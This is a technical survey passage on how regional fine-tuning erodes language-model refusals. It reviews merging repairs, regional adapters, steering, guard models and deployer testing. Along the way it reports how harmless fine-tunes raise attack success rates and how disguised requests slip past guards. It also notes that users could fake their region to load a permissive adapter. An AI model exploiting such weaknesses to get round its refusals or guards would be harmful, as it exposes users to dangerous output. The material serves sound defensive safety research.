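Researchers have devised more selective ways to merge, each suited to a different kind of conflict. Yadav and colleagues designed TIES for fine-tunes that push the same weight in opposite directions. It has three steps:

1. Trim each task vector by setting its smaller changes to zero and keeping only the largest, for instance the top 20%.
2. For each weight, add up the changes that remain. The sign of the total decides the direction in which the merged model will move.
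3. Average the changes that have this sign and ignore the others.

In the table below, TIES merges two task vectors. The first two weights have the same changes as the value and safety axes above.

| Weight | Change for A | Change for B | Plain average | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (value) | 0.80 | −0.70 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 2 (safety) | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| 3 (other) | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.60 |

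TIES works well on the third weight, where region A's tiny change would have diluted region B's large one. On the first weight, it keeps region A's change in full and discards region B's, because 0.80 is slightly larger than 0.70. TIES can therefore stop opposed values from cancelling out, but only by discarding one of them. It also leaves the damage to safety in place, since both fine-tunes agree on that change.

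DARE, short for "drop and rescale", is meant for fine-tunes whose many small, redundant changes interfere with each other. It deletes a random share p of the changes in each task vector and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). If p is 90%, one change in ten remains and becomes ten times as large. Two vectors then both change the same weight only 1% of the time. But the average change to each weight stays the same, so if two regional fine-tunes push the model in opposite directions, DARE spreads the conflict across different weights without removing it. Developers often apply TIES to the remaining changes, a combination called DARE-TIES.

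Layer swapping, which Bandarkar and colleagues introduced, combines fine-tuned models by taking different layers from each, so it suits skills that depend on different layers. A model's first and last layers tend to handle language, while the middle ones have more to do with behaviour. A developer can therefore take the outer layers from a model tuned for Korean and the middle layers from one tuned for safety. Layer swapping wouldn't obviously help combine two regions' values, which probably depend on many of the same layers.

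### Repairing a single fine-tune

Merging can also be used to undo some of the harm from a single fine-tune. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) merged fine-tuned models with the versions from before the fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − λ)θ₀ + λθ₁ = θ₀ + λτ₁.

This shrinks the task vector. On the two axes above, halving region A's vector would give (0.8, 0.4), with half the damage and half the benefit. But the curvature formulas from earlier suggest a better trade-off. If the safety loss starts at its minimum, the damage grows with λ², so half the update does only a quarter of the damage. For example, if the full update would cut a refusal's probability from 95% to 35%, half the update would cut it only to 74%. If the fine-tune ends at the minimum of its own task loss, half the update achieves three quarters of the improvement.

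Farn and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA on conversations between patients and doctors, which raised its attack success rate (ASR) from 1.2% to 38.9% on the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues had used. Merging the fine-tuned model with the original lowered its ASR to 4.1%, and its medical answers remained as close to real doctors' answers as before. Merging also lowered ASR from 12.4% to 6.4% after training on reasoning problems, and from 11.7% to 4.3% after training on code. Qwen2.5 had lost little safety in most of these fine-tunes, so there was less to recover.

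For the medical model, merging with DARE or with SLERP (which interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line) left ASR at 23% or 24%. These rates may have little to do with the methods themselves, because Farn and colleagues chose λ separately for each method, by how well the merged model did its task. A developer who chooses λ this way can easily end up with an unsafe model.

This method is attractive to a regional team because it requires only the starting model and no safety data. However, Farn and colleagues tested it only in English and on four tasks, none of which involved values. The method also can't make a model safer than its starting point except by luck, so an organisation that received an already damaged model would need another method.

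One possibility is to add a safety vector. Bhardwaj and colleagues (2024) built one by fine-tuning a safe model on harmful data and subtracting the weights of the resulting harmful model from those of the safe one. The repaired model is

θ = θ₁ + λ(θ_safe − θ_harmful).

If the harmful model is at (0.2, 0), the safety vector is (0.8, 0). Adding half of this vector to the average of the region A and region B models moves that average from (0.6, 0.05) to (1.0, 0.05), which restores safety but not either region's values. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as effective for realigning compromised models. In practice, a safety vector is unlikely to lie exactly along one axis, so adding it could also make the model refuse harmless questions.

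In *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud and colleagues (2024) found that a merged model readily inherits misalignment from the models that go into it. An agency that merges a downloaded Malay model into its own should therefore test the download first, and test the merged model even if the download passes.

### Merging compared with mixing the data

A team with access to all the training data could train one model on it instead of merging. Aakanksha and colleagues compared the two approaches using Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model that had not been optimised for safety. They trained one copy only on safety data and another only on general instructions, then merged the two. The comparison model was trained on a mixture with 15% safety data. They tested all the models in English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Arabic and Russian.

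The table shows how much each version reduced harmful answers relative to the starting model and, for ordinary requests, how often GPT-4 preferred its answers.

| Method | Harm reduction, supervised | Preferred, supervised | Harm reduction, DPO | Preferred, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed data | 56.6% | 67.4% | 54.7% | 71.0% |
| Plain weighted average | 49.1% | 76.0% | 48.6% | 75.0% |
| SLERP | 58.2% | 72.6% | 57.8% | 78.0% |
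| TIES | 45.2% | 74.9% | 65.1% | 63.6% |
| DARE-TIES | 56.1% | 70.0% | 55.9% | 78.5% |

Aakanksha and colleagues conclude that merging models beats mixing training data, but for safety this holds only for the DPO models. Among the supervised models, three of the four merges were less safe than the model trained on mixed data. TIES was the least safe method for supervised models and the safest for DPO models, so a team can't choose a merging rule by its general reputation. The comparison between rules also isn't quite fair, because all of them except the plain average could use different proportions at different depths of the network.

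Results also differed widely between languages, which the averages don't show. Among the DPO models, TIES made Russian answers about 15% safer than mixing did, while plain weight averaging made English answers almost 25% less safe.

The same team also trained a separate model for each of the six languages, including safety data each time, and merged the models with TIES. The merged model was up to 6.6% less harmful than a model trained on all the languages together. Merging only the English, French and Spanish models improved on the six-language merge by about 2% on safety and 6% on general quality. Aakanksha and colleagues take this as some evidence of interference between languages, though English, French and Spanish are also more closely related to one another than the full six are.

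Merging more models will probably cause some decline, because three task vectors form three pairs that can interact, while six form 15. The goals of these six fine-tunes didn't contradict each other, so merging six regions' values, which may conflict, could well cause a larger decline.

### English safety and four other languages

Shin and Hwang's *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) is the most detailed test of merging safety into language fine-tunes. They started with two finished assistants, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. From each, they trained an English safety expert on 2,000 safety examples and separate experts for Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu on 70,000 to 80,000 ordinary instructions per language. They then merged the safety expert with each language expert.

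Their version of layer swapping chooses the layers automatically:

1. For each layer, measure how much each expert's weights changed, relative to the size of the original weights.
2. Divide each expert's figures by their total, so that its shares add up to 1.
3. Subtract the language expert's share from the safety expert's.
4. If the difference is above 0.001, use the safety expert's layer. If it is below −0.001, use the language expert's layer. Otherwise, average the two.

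For example, if a layer accounts for 3.4% of the safety expert's change and 3.0% of the language expert's, the difference is 0.4 percentage points and the merged model uses the safety expert's layer. A module-wise version makes the same choice separately for the two main parts of each layer. However, large changes aren't necessarily the important ones, as the curvature examples showed.

The researchers compared this with the older methods, including a fixed swap in which Llama's language expert supplied the bottom eight and top four layers. They tested every model on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages, and had two language models judge the answers. The table shows the average share of unsafe answers across the four languages.

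| Version | Llama, Gemma as judge | Llama, Qwen3Guard as judge | Qwen3, Gemma as judge | Qwen3, Qwen3Guard as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 46.0% | 32.6% | 41.4% | 22.2% |
| Language expert | 53.9% | 37.8% | 51.9% | 32.3% |
| English safety expert | 24.2% | 16.0% | 41.3% | 21.6% |
| Trained on both data sets | 38.7% | 26.0% | 42.7% | 25.8% |
| Task arithmetic | 34.9% | 23.0% | 42.5% | 25.7% |
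| TIES | 35.5% | 24.4% | 45.2% | 27.2% |
| DARE | 38.0% | 24.6% | 43.8% | 25.1% |
| Fixed layer swap | 31.5% | 21.2% | 40.0% | 21.5% |
| Layer-wise swap | 31.4% | 18.7% | 38.1% | 21.5% |
| Module-wise swap | 31.4% | 19.3% | 39.4% | 21.8% |

Ordinary language training made both models less safe, and every merge restored at least some of the lost safety. On Llama, all the merges were also safer than the original assistant. Korean accounts for much of the improvement. As judged by Gemma, language training raised the share of unsafe answers in Korean from 37.8% to 57.9%, and the layer-wise swap cut it to 12.8%. In Swahili, the swap cut the share only from 58.5% to 48.8%, and TIES did better than the swap according to both judges.

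On Llama, however, the English safety expert alone was safer than any of the merges. Merging is meant to add the language expert's skills, but the Llama language experts scored lower than the original assistant on tests of knowledge and maths in their own languages, and only about one point higher on reading. The layer-wise merge beat the English safety expert by no more than two points on any of the three tests, and it gave unsafe answers 31.4% of the time, compared with 24.2% for the safety expert. A team choosing between them might reasonably skip the language training, unless it improved the model's fluency in ways these tests didn't measure.

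The Qwen3 results show a different limit. Safety training cut unsafe answers in English from 21.9% to 1.9% but hardly changed the average in the other four languages, so merging could add little. The layer-wise swap improved on the original assistant by 3.3 points when measured with Gemma and 0.7 with Qwen3Guard. In Swahili, the safety expert was no safer than the original, so the merge had no improvement to carry over. The original gave unsafe answers to 72.9% of requests, the safety expert to 75.8% and the layer-wise merge to 74.3%.

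Shin and Hwang didn't test for over-refusal. Some of the safest versions may also refuse many harmless questions, as happened with replay.

### When the judges disagree

The two judges scored the same answers but reached very different conclusions in one language. The table shows their figures for the original Llama assistant and how often each judge agreed with human reviewers on a sample of 50 requests per language.

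| Language | Unsafe, according to Gemma | Unsafe, according to Qwen3Guard | Gemma agrees with humans | Qwen3Guard agrees with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 37.8% | 36.1% | 88% | 100% |
| Bengali | 42.8% | 36.6% | 80% | 86% |
| Swahili | 55.9% | 14.7% | 64% | 70% |
| Telugu | 47.4% | 42.8% | 76% | 86% |

In Swahili, the judges must have disagreed about at least 41% of the answers. The human check doesn't settle which judge was right, because 64% and 70% of 50 answers differ by only three answers. If those error rates held for the whole test, the true share of unsafe answers could be anywhere from about 20% to 45%. That range is wider than most of the differences between merging methods, so the Swahili results can't show which method is best.

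The reviewers also read GPT-5's Korean translations of the answers, and a translation can turn a garbled sentence into a clear one. This could matter for one of the answers that Shin and Hwang present as an improvement. When a user asks in Swahili how to ruin someone's reputation at work, the merged model begins with words that mean roughly "No, I can give information about ways to harm", then discusses respectful workplaces. This is presumably a garbled refusal, but a judge that reads it literally would have reason to call it unsafe.

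An unusable answer can also be rated safe. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examines 200 answers in Chinese and Hindi that a judge had labelled non-harmful. Of these, 40.0% were genuine refusals, while 51.5% either declined because of the language or failed to provide a usable answer. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety project for African languages, has its judge rate safety and language quality separately, with a category for answers that are harmless only because they are incoherent or off topic. A team could use separate ratings like these to tell whether merging had taught a model to refuse in Swahili or had only made its Swahili worse.

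Genuine refusals are rarer in languages with little training data. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three assistants in 23 languages and found that they refused 87.9% of harmful requests in well-resourced languages and 43.9% in the others. In those other languages, the models' internal states still indicated whether a request was harmful, but the signal was weaker and less often strong enough to trigger a refusal. Aziz and colleagues improved refusals by reading that signal with a small classifier and adjusting its threshold, in some cases using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. For a language like Swahili, this might work better than merging in safety training from English.

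### Merging safety into a model that never had it

Microsoft researchers used merging at an earlier stage of development. Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, adapted Google's Gemma 3 to Chichewa, which is spoken in Malawi, and to Māori. They started from the raw pretrained weights, so their language experts had missed Google's instruction and safety training altogether. To add it, they computed

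θ = θ_raw + α(θ_assistant − θ_raw) + β(θ_expert − θ_raw),

where θ_assistant is Google's finished assistant. For Chichewa, α was 0.4 and β was 0.6.

Merging restored much of what the experts lacked. On ToxiGen, a test about toxic statements where higher scores are better, the smaller Chichewa expert scored 42.5%, the merged model 77.6% and Google's assistant 81.5%. The merged model also kept the gains in Chichewa. But its rate on a second toxicity test was still about four times the assistant's (1.44 against 0.35), and the same was true of the larger model.

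These tests were all in English and covered toxicity and social bias, not compliance with harmful requests. They don't show how the model behaves in Chichewa, which a Malawian ministry would want to know. Zamir and colleagues write that merging is unlikely to guarantee safety across languages on its own, and they recommend building both safety data that reflect local norms and separate guard models for particular languages.

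### A merge of opposed values

In *CultureMERT*, Kanatas and colleagues adapted a music model to Turkish, Greek and two Indian traditions, then merged the four versions. The merged model labelled non-Western recordings about as well as a model trained on all the traditions together, and did no worse on Western music. This is encouraging for merging cultural knowledge, but less so for values, because values can conflict. A model can recognise both Turkish and Indian scales without contradiction, but regional values can require opposite advice on the same question, such as whether a host should open a present at once or wait.

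*Cultural Palette* by Yuan, Di and colleagues (2024) comes closest to merging opposed values. They used GPT-4o to write a separate answer for each of five continents to 7,805 questions that people in many countries had asked chatbots. They then trained a model for each continent to prefer that continent's answer to the other four. The Asian, European, American and Oceanian models therefore learned to reject the answers that the African model learned to prefer, so the five models' task vectors should conflict far more than those for Korean and English safety.

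Yuan and colleagues merged the five models in several ways, including TIES, and checked whether the merged model's answers agreed with the reference answers for each continent. The fixed merges did only moderately well, and their results varied between continents. We would expect this from the two-axis example, but it doesn't prove that opposed values caused the problem. The reference answers came from GPT-4o, an American model, so a high score for Africa means agreement with the answers GPT-4o generated for Africa. The merging tests measured only this agreement, so they can't show whether the merged models still refused harmful requests.

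The version with the best results merges the models only partly. It keeps part of each continent's weights separate and applies more or less of each part depending on the country named in the prompt.

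## Keeping regional values outside the shared weights

A developer can go further than Yuan and colleagues did and keep everything region-specific outside the shared weights. The safety-trained weights stay frozen, each region gets its own small module, and software picks a module for each request. The module can be a text prompt, a series of trained vectors or a LoRA adapter. Because no two regions train the same weights, training for one region can't disturb another.

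### One request from start to finish

Suppose a Turkish newspaper uses a model to moderate readers' comments, and somebody replies to a columnist with an "OK" hand sign. The gesture means "fine" in the United States but is rude in Turkey. A system with separate regional modules could handle the comment in five steps:

1. Identify the region. The newspaper's account settings may already give it. If not, a component called a router guesses the culture from the text.
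2. Check the request. A guard model, a separate and usually smaller model that labels text as safe or unsafe, compares the request with Turkish rules.
3. Choose the module. The software loads the Turkish adapter, or no adapter if none of the available regions fits.
4. Answer. The frozen model and the adapter together produce a verdict on the comment.
5. Check the answer. The guard reads the draft, and the software replaces it with a refusal if it breaks a rule.

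With no adapter loaded, the user gets the original model with its refusals intact.

### One adapter per culture

CultureManager, the system described in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, trains a separate LoRA adapter for each culture and uses a router to choose among them. Its training data is tailored to the tasks the model will do. For each task and culture, GPT-4o uses a few unlabelled examples to write web searches, such as one for the ways Spaniards express hostility on social media. A search agent summarises the pages it finds, and GPT-4o turns the summaries into labelled examples in the task's format. Each adapter is trained on about 1,000 of these examples. The router is the original model, prompted to pick the culture that best fits the text from a list that includes "Others".

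In the main test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct performed ten classification tasks, two each for Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Spanish and Turkish culture. The tasks included detecting hate speech, gender bias and spam. In a second test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct classified statements about customs in China, Germany, South Korea, Spain and Turkey as true or false. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the five cultures in each test. The survey models were trained on 50 World Values Survey questions, and the "expanded" models on a larger set of examples based on the survey.

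| Training | Ten tasks (Llama) | Customs (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 42.2% |
| None, but with a national persona in the prompt | 48.7% | 31.6% |
| Survey, one model per culture | 43.5% | 47.2% |
| Survey, one model for all cultures | 39.9% | 49.8% |
| Expanded survey, one model per culture | 47.9% | 53.1% |
| Expanded survey, one model for all cultures | 50.2% | 54.0% |
| CultureManager | 54.9% | 60.0% |

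The clearest sign of interference is that one model trained on all five cultures' survey answers scored 39.9%, compared with 43.5% for five separate models. But in the other three comparisons, pooling the cultures raised the average by 0.9 to 2.6 points.

CultureManager beat the better of the shared fine-tunes by nearly five points on the ten tasks and by six on customs. Its training data also differed, so keeping the cultures separate can't explain the whole improvement. Chinese spam detection, which has little to do with national values, accounts for more than half of the lead on the ten tasks.

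In a fairer comparison, a single model was trained on all of CultureManager's own data. This pooled model lost more than the survey models had, which supports keeping the adapters separate. However, *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* attributes the larger loss to the mixture of task formats. Some of the interference may therefore be between tasks, such as spotting spam and spotting threats, and would have occurred even within a single culture.

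With a larger model, an adapter didn't always score much higher than a prompt. On the Arabic tasks with Llama-3.3-70B, CultureManager averaged 67.6% and the persona prompt alone averaged 67.2%. But on the Bengali tasks, CultureManager averaged 50.7%, compared with 33.0% for the original model and 18.2% for the persona prompt.

### When the router is wrong

The router picked the intended culture more than 95% of the time on most tasks. It did worse on spam, which contains fewer cultural clues. In the main test each culture had its own language, so the router could have succeeded just by recognising Arabic or Turkish. A service for several Arab countries would need to tell Emirati users from Egyptian ones, which is much harder.

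Nobody measured what a wrong choice costs. Suppose the right adapter gives locally appropriate advice 80% of the time and a wrong one 50%. A router that is right 95% of the time then delivers

0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 50% = 78.5%.

A loss of 1.5 points is small, but it probably falls repeatedly on the same people, such as emigrants and anyone writing in a second language. The loss may be even smaller on classification tasks, because most of the survey-trained Llama adapters that Adilazuarda and colleagues tested weren't the best at classifying their own culture's texts.

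The type of routing error also matters. If the router wrongly outputs "Others", the user gets the original model, which is fairly safe. If it loads another country's adapter, the user might get instructions for growing cannabis where that is a crime. A user could also try to get such instructions by pretending to live elsewhere. A deployer that serves only one country can avoid these problems by specifying the adapter in its settings instead of using a router.

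### Soft prompts

A soft prompt is smaller than an adapter. A language model turns each token of its input into a vector, and a soft prompt is a short series of extra vectors, corresponding to no words, placed before those of the user's text. Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning*, made soft prompts of ten vectors for Saudi Arabia, the United States, China and India. For Llama-3.1-8B, ten vectors contain 10 × 4,096 = 40,960 numbers, fewer than a rank-8 adapter needs for one large weight matrix.

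Masoud and colleagues tried to match each country's published scores on the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of culture, such as individualism. A model gets such scores only after answering the whole questionnaire, so there is no loss for each token and ordinary training doesn't work. They used guided trial and error instead. They had the model answer the questionnaire with each of seven candidate prompts, then mixed and altered the candidates, favouring those whose scores came closest to the country's. They repeated this for up to 50 rounds.

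The average error fell in 15 of 16 combinations of model and country. For the United States on Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 21.9 points to 2.9. But this error was measured on the same questionnaire used to search for the soft prompts. They did less well on the World Values Survey, which was not used in the search. There, ordinary prompts containing a few handwritten cultural examples came closer to the real values than soft prompts did in 9 of the 16 combinations, including all four for Saudi Arabia. A team that can write good examples may not need soft prompts.

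*Whispers of Many Shores* (Feng, Chan and colleagues, 2025) also describes its system as soft prompt tuning, although its discussion section attributes the cultural "experts" to prompt engineering. The system sends each question to up to five of 20 national experts and combines their replies. It had an alignment score of 0.820, compared with 0.208 for a simpler baseline, but took an average of 44.9 seconds to respond, compared with 5.8 for the baseline.

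That score is a weak measure of answer quality because it is the share of replies that came from countries the system itself had judged relevant, and it correlated at 0.99 with the number of experts consulted. The combined answers also serve a different purpose from a regional model's. When asked about neighbours who are addicted to drugs, the system compared attitudes in the United States, Vietnam, India, Thailand and China, which may not help someone who wants advice for one country.

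### Values over a ten-turn conversation

A regional module has to keep working as a conversation goes on. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model vs. User* with two pairs of Schwartz's values that tend to conflict, self-direction with security and universalism with power. One model played a user and pushed for one of the values for ten turns, while the researchers steered the assistant towards the same value or its opposite. Without steering, the three assistants generally favoured self-direction and universalism.

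One way of steering was a system prompt. The other was activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal state h as it writes:

h′ = h + αa.

Here a is the average state for texts expressing one value minus the average for texts expressing the other, and α sets the strength. Each method also had an adaptive version. For system prompts, another model checked for drift and inserted reminders. For activation steering, the strength became α × σ(−h·a), which weakens the steering when the state already points in the direction of a. The steering has 12% of its full strength when h·a is 2 and 88% when h·a is −2.

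When the assistant and the user promoted opposing values, the value the model already favoured prevailed in 39 of 48 cases, regardless of which side promoted it. This is a problem for regional teams, who usually want a module because their country's values differ from the base model's.

Models that initially favoured the value they were told to favour often drifted away from it in later turns. In one test, a system prompt told Qwen3-14B to favour self-direction while the user argued for security. On a scale where positive numbers indicate self-direction, Qwen scored 2.10 in the first turn and only 0.1 to 0.4 from the second turn on. Llama-3.1-8B, told to favour power, had drifted back to universalism by the seventh turn, even though the user was also pushing for power.

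Models drifted back less under activation steering than under system prompts, but steering in some directions made the text incoherent. When the researchers steered Qwen towards security and the user also pushed towards security, its coherence score fell from 83.5 to 25.0 out of 100 because it kept repeating itself. A tester would notice the repetition at once, but the drift under system prompts is harder to catch because the replies remain fluent and the first one looks right.

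The value scores come from a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state, and Liscio and colleagues didn't check them against human judgements, so small shifts in the scores mean little. They also didn't test adapters, so it is unknown whether trained values are more stable under pressure from a user.

### An active adapter can still weaken refusals

None of these four studies tested whether its method changed the model's refusals of harmful requests. Storing an adapter separately does not guarantee that refusals are preserved, because an active adapter has the same effect as a permanently merged one. Guo and colleagues' longer LoRA run on harmless examples badly weakened Llama's refusals, and storing that adapter separately would only limit the damage to users who receive the adapter.

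Keeping each region's update separate stops damage from building up across regions. If two regions' updates, d₁ and d₂, are never active together, the cross term d₁ᵀHd₂ that made stacking unpredictable never arises. It returns if a developer switches on two adapters at once, such as one for Estonia and one for teaching maths. Soft prompts and activation steering don't change the weights, but they change the internal states that lead to a refusal, so they need the same safety tests.

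Developers can also try to repair safety at run time. Gan, Li and Luo (2026) did this for models specialised in code, maths and medicine in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*. Their method, CREST, lets the specialised model write up to 15 tokens, then checks whether the model's internal state resembles the states that accompany unsafe answers. If it does, CREST adds a correction derived from a general-purpose assistant while the model writes the next 50 tokens.

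The share of insecure code fell from 18% to 14%, and the maths model's accuracy on safety-sensitive requests rose from 92% to 96%. The medical model refused 99% of unsafe requests both before and after. Scores on ordinary tasks changed by about a point at most, and answers took 1.3 times as long. The same approach might protect a model with a regional adapter, but a correction from a general-purpose assistant could bring back refusals that the regional policy had removed on purpose.

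### Guards for local rules

A guard model can catch harmful answers that a weakened model would let through, and a team can retrain or replace it without changing the main model. *IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3-4B to label requests and answers in English and ten Indian languages. On requests, the guard's F1 score was 92.3% for jailbreaks, 86.7% for general harms and 85.2% for culture-specific harms, such as those involving religion or caste. On answers, its score for culture-specific harms was only 82.5%. The guard is therefore weakest on culture-specific harms, which are the reason to have a local guard.

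The training data may be part of the reason. Bramhecha and colleagues took their examples from the data set behind *CultureGuard* (2025), an earlier multilingual guard, and translated them with Google Translate. The culture-specific examples were originally in Hindi, so the Tamil versions are translations of material for Hindi speakers. Even so, IndicGuard outscored the earlier guard by about 5.6 points. On requests in six languages outside its training data, IndicGuard's F1 ranged from 75.3% for Konkani to 83.9% for Nepali.

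Bramhecha and colleagues also report an over-refusal rate of zero on XSTest, but their other figures cast doubt on this. They give a refusal rate of 58.44%, or 263 of the test's 450 prompts, but the standard version of XSTest contains only 200 harmful prompts. If they used that version, the model must have refused at least 63 of the 250 harmless prompts, about a quarter. Their published rates are consistent only if the analysis treated 449 of the 450 prompts as harmful.

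*BabelSafe* (2026), which first appeared as ML-Bench and Guard, derives its categories from legal texts. Its developers collected 17 laws, bills, guidelines and policy frameworks on AI, covering 13 language settings. A language model read each article in the original language and listed what it prohibits. It then split compound rules, merged duplicates and grouped the remaining rules into categories, 19 for Brazil and six for Turkey. Language models used each rule to generate requests that break it and similar requests that don't. They also rewrote the prohibited requests to look like ordinary professional or official business.

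Many of the rules concern AI developers' duties, such as labelling AI-generated content, and have little to do with a country's values. Some of the sources have no legal force, including an American executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

The table shows how often three guards flagged each kind of text as unsafe. BabelGuard-7B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard received the relevant rule with each text, but Qwen3Guard did not. The same team trained BabelGuard-7B on this kind of material. The Qwen3Guard model has 8 billion parameters and belongs to the guard family that Shin and Hwang used as a judge.

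| Guard | Requests that break a rule | Disguised requests that break a rule | Similar but harmless requests | Answers that break a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabelGuard-7B | 99% | 97% | 19% | 49% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 94% | 72% | 0% | 44% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 44% | 4% | 0% | 3% |

Qwen3Guard's results show that a general guard may do little to enforce local rules it has not been given. BabelGuard did far better but missed half of the prohibited answers, so a system that relied on it would check requests much better than answers. Real use would also be harder than the test, because nobody knows in advance which rule a request might break.

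Adding a guard can greatly increase over-refusal. In the earlier example, a model complied with 15% of harmful requests and refused 2% of harmless ones after a regional fine-tune. On the disguised set, BabelGuard missed 3% of harmful requests and flagged 19% of harmless ones. If it checked the model's requests with the same error rates, and the two models made their mistakes independently, only 15% × 3% = 0.45% of harmful requests would get through, but the system would refuse 2% + 98% × 19% = 20.6% of harmless ones. The 0.45% figure is probably too low, because a well-disguised request may get past both models.

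A team also needs local material to test its guard. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) uses difficult queries written by 155 African experts in fields such as healthcare, and its results suggest that English-centred tests overestimate how safe models are in other languages. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) covers 25 types of harm for each country, based on local institutions, online platforms and laws.

### Choosing a method

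The methods differ in how deeply they change the model and in how they tend to fail.

| Method | What it changes | How to undo it | Main cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | The input text | Delete the prompt | A longer input for every request | Values drift back during a conversation |
| Soft prompt | A few input vectors | Remove the vectors | A search for each country and model | A good survey score with little change in advice |
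| Adapter | The effective weights | Switch it off | Data, training and safety tests for each region | Weaker refusals, or the wrong region's adapter |
| Guard | Nothing inside the main model | Remove the guard | A second model on every request | Missed harm, or blocked harmless requests |

A team serving one country should probably start with a text prompt and a guard, since both are easy to change and neither affects the weights. Arif and colleagues found that prompts can achieve a lot when they state the local custom as well as the country. An adapter is easier to justify where prompts fail badly, as the persona prompt did on the Bengali tasks with the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The team would then have to test refusals with the adapter on, in long conversations as well as single replies.

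## What deployers inherit and what they must test

Whichever method a regional team chooses, someone has to test the adapted model, often an organisation that did none of the training. A deployer, the organisation that offers the model to users, may get it from a regional team in a neighbouring country, which got the original model from a developer on another continent.

### Who has the safety data and who sees the failures

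A regional team can get access to a model in three main ways. It can download open weights. It can upload examples to a developer's fine-tuning service, which keeps the tuned weights on the developer's computers. Or it can have the developer adapt the model, as OpenAI does for governments.

| | Open weights | Fine-tuning service | Developer adapts the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the original safety data | The developer, unless it publishes them | The developer | The developer |
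| Who can rerun the developer's private tests | The developer, if it gets the adapted weights | The developer | The developer |
| Who can run public tests | Anyone with the weights | The regional team and the deployer | Anyone with access to the product |
| Who can repair the weights | Anyone with the weights | The developer, or the team by uploading new data | The developer |
| Who sees harmful answers in use | The deployer | The deployer, and the developer if the contract allows | Whoever runs the product |

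When a ministry runs an open-weight model on its own servers, it can see failures in its logs but lacks the refusal examples used to train the model. The developer has those examples and could best repair the failures, but it doesn't see the logs. A few developers, including Olmo's, publish their training data, which makes it much easier for a deployer to replay the original refusals.

A fine-tuning service keeps the data, weights and private tests in one place, but this doesn't guarantee a safe result. In 2023, Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmless examples, and the model became much more compliant with harmful requests. OpenAI's checks may well have improved since. Customers can't project updates or merge the tuned model with the original, because both require the weights. They can still add safety examples to the data they upload and put a guard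 model around the result.

Suppose an Indonesian ministry finds that Sahabat-AI gives dangerous medical advice. The cause could be Sahabat-AI's own training, SEA-LION's, or the model that SEA-LION started from. The ministry can find out only if somebody kept the weights from each stage or tested them at the time. Before signing a contract, the ministry should ask each supplier to name the exact model version it started from and provide safety results from before and after its training.

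### Why the developer's results no longer apply

A published safety result describes one set of weights, which the developer tested with particular instructions and filters, usually in a few languages. Regional training changes those weights. The deployer normally writes new instructions too, and the downloaded model doesn't include filters that run on the developer's service.

A deployer can't rely on the original model's safety figure to describe its adapted model, even as an upper or lower limit. In Guo and colleagues' LoRA runs, Llama's attack success rate (ASR) fell after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples but rose steeply after 5,000.

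An update to the underlying model creates the same problem again. A deployer using open weights can stay on the old version but will miss any safety improvements in the new one. Customers of a developer's service may have to switch, because developers retire old models. The regional team must then either repeat its fine-tuning on the new model or apply the old weight changes to it, which may no longer work.

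The developer's update and the regional change can be unsafe together even if each is fairly safe alone, just as two successive fine-tunes can be. The developer and the regional team will both miss this if each tests only its own change on the old model.

### OpenAI's limits on localisation

OpenAI published rules for localisation in February 2026. Some apply wherever its models run, including in government projects. These forbid using the models to enable severe harms such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, to manipulate people, or to erode participation in civic processes. OpenAI also promises to protect people's privacy.

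Stricter rules apply to products OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. In these products, localisation may change the language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires OpenAI to omit something, each affected answer will tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. OpenAI will also label any information it adds.

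Which rules apply therefore depends on who runs the Emirati chatbot. If OpenAI runs it as a version of ChatGPT, a political line that altered the balance of facts would break the stricter rules. If the government builds its own app on an OpenAI model, only the general limits clearly apply.

The general limits come from the "red-line principles" in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, describes a related promise never to intentionally use system messages to compromise objectivity in its own products. This promise covers only system messages and deliberate acts, so a fine-tune that accidentally changed how a model described a war would not break it. The February rule is broader because it covers localisation by any method.

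In October 2026, OpenAI rewrote the Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Developers still direct their applications within boundaries that OpenAI sets, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The new version also adds a default of following relevant social norms. This could conflict with the rule about facts in a country where people normally avoid criticising the ruler, though a firm rule presumably overrides a default.

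The February limits probably still apply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. But it is unclear whether the new Spec keeps the exact wording that the localisation rules relied on.

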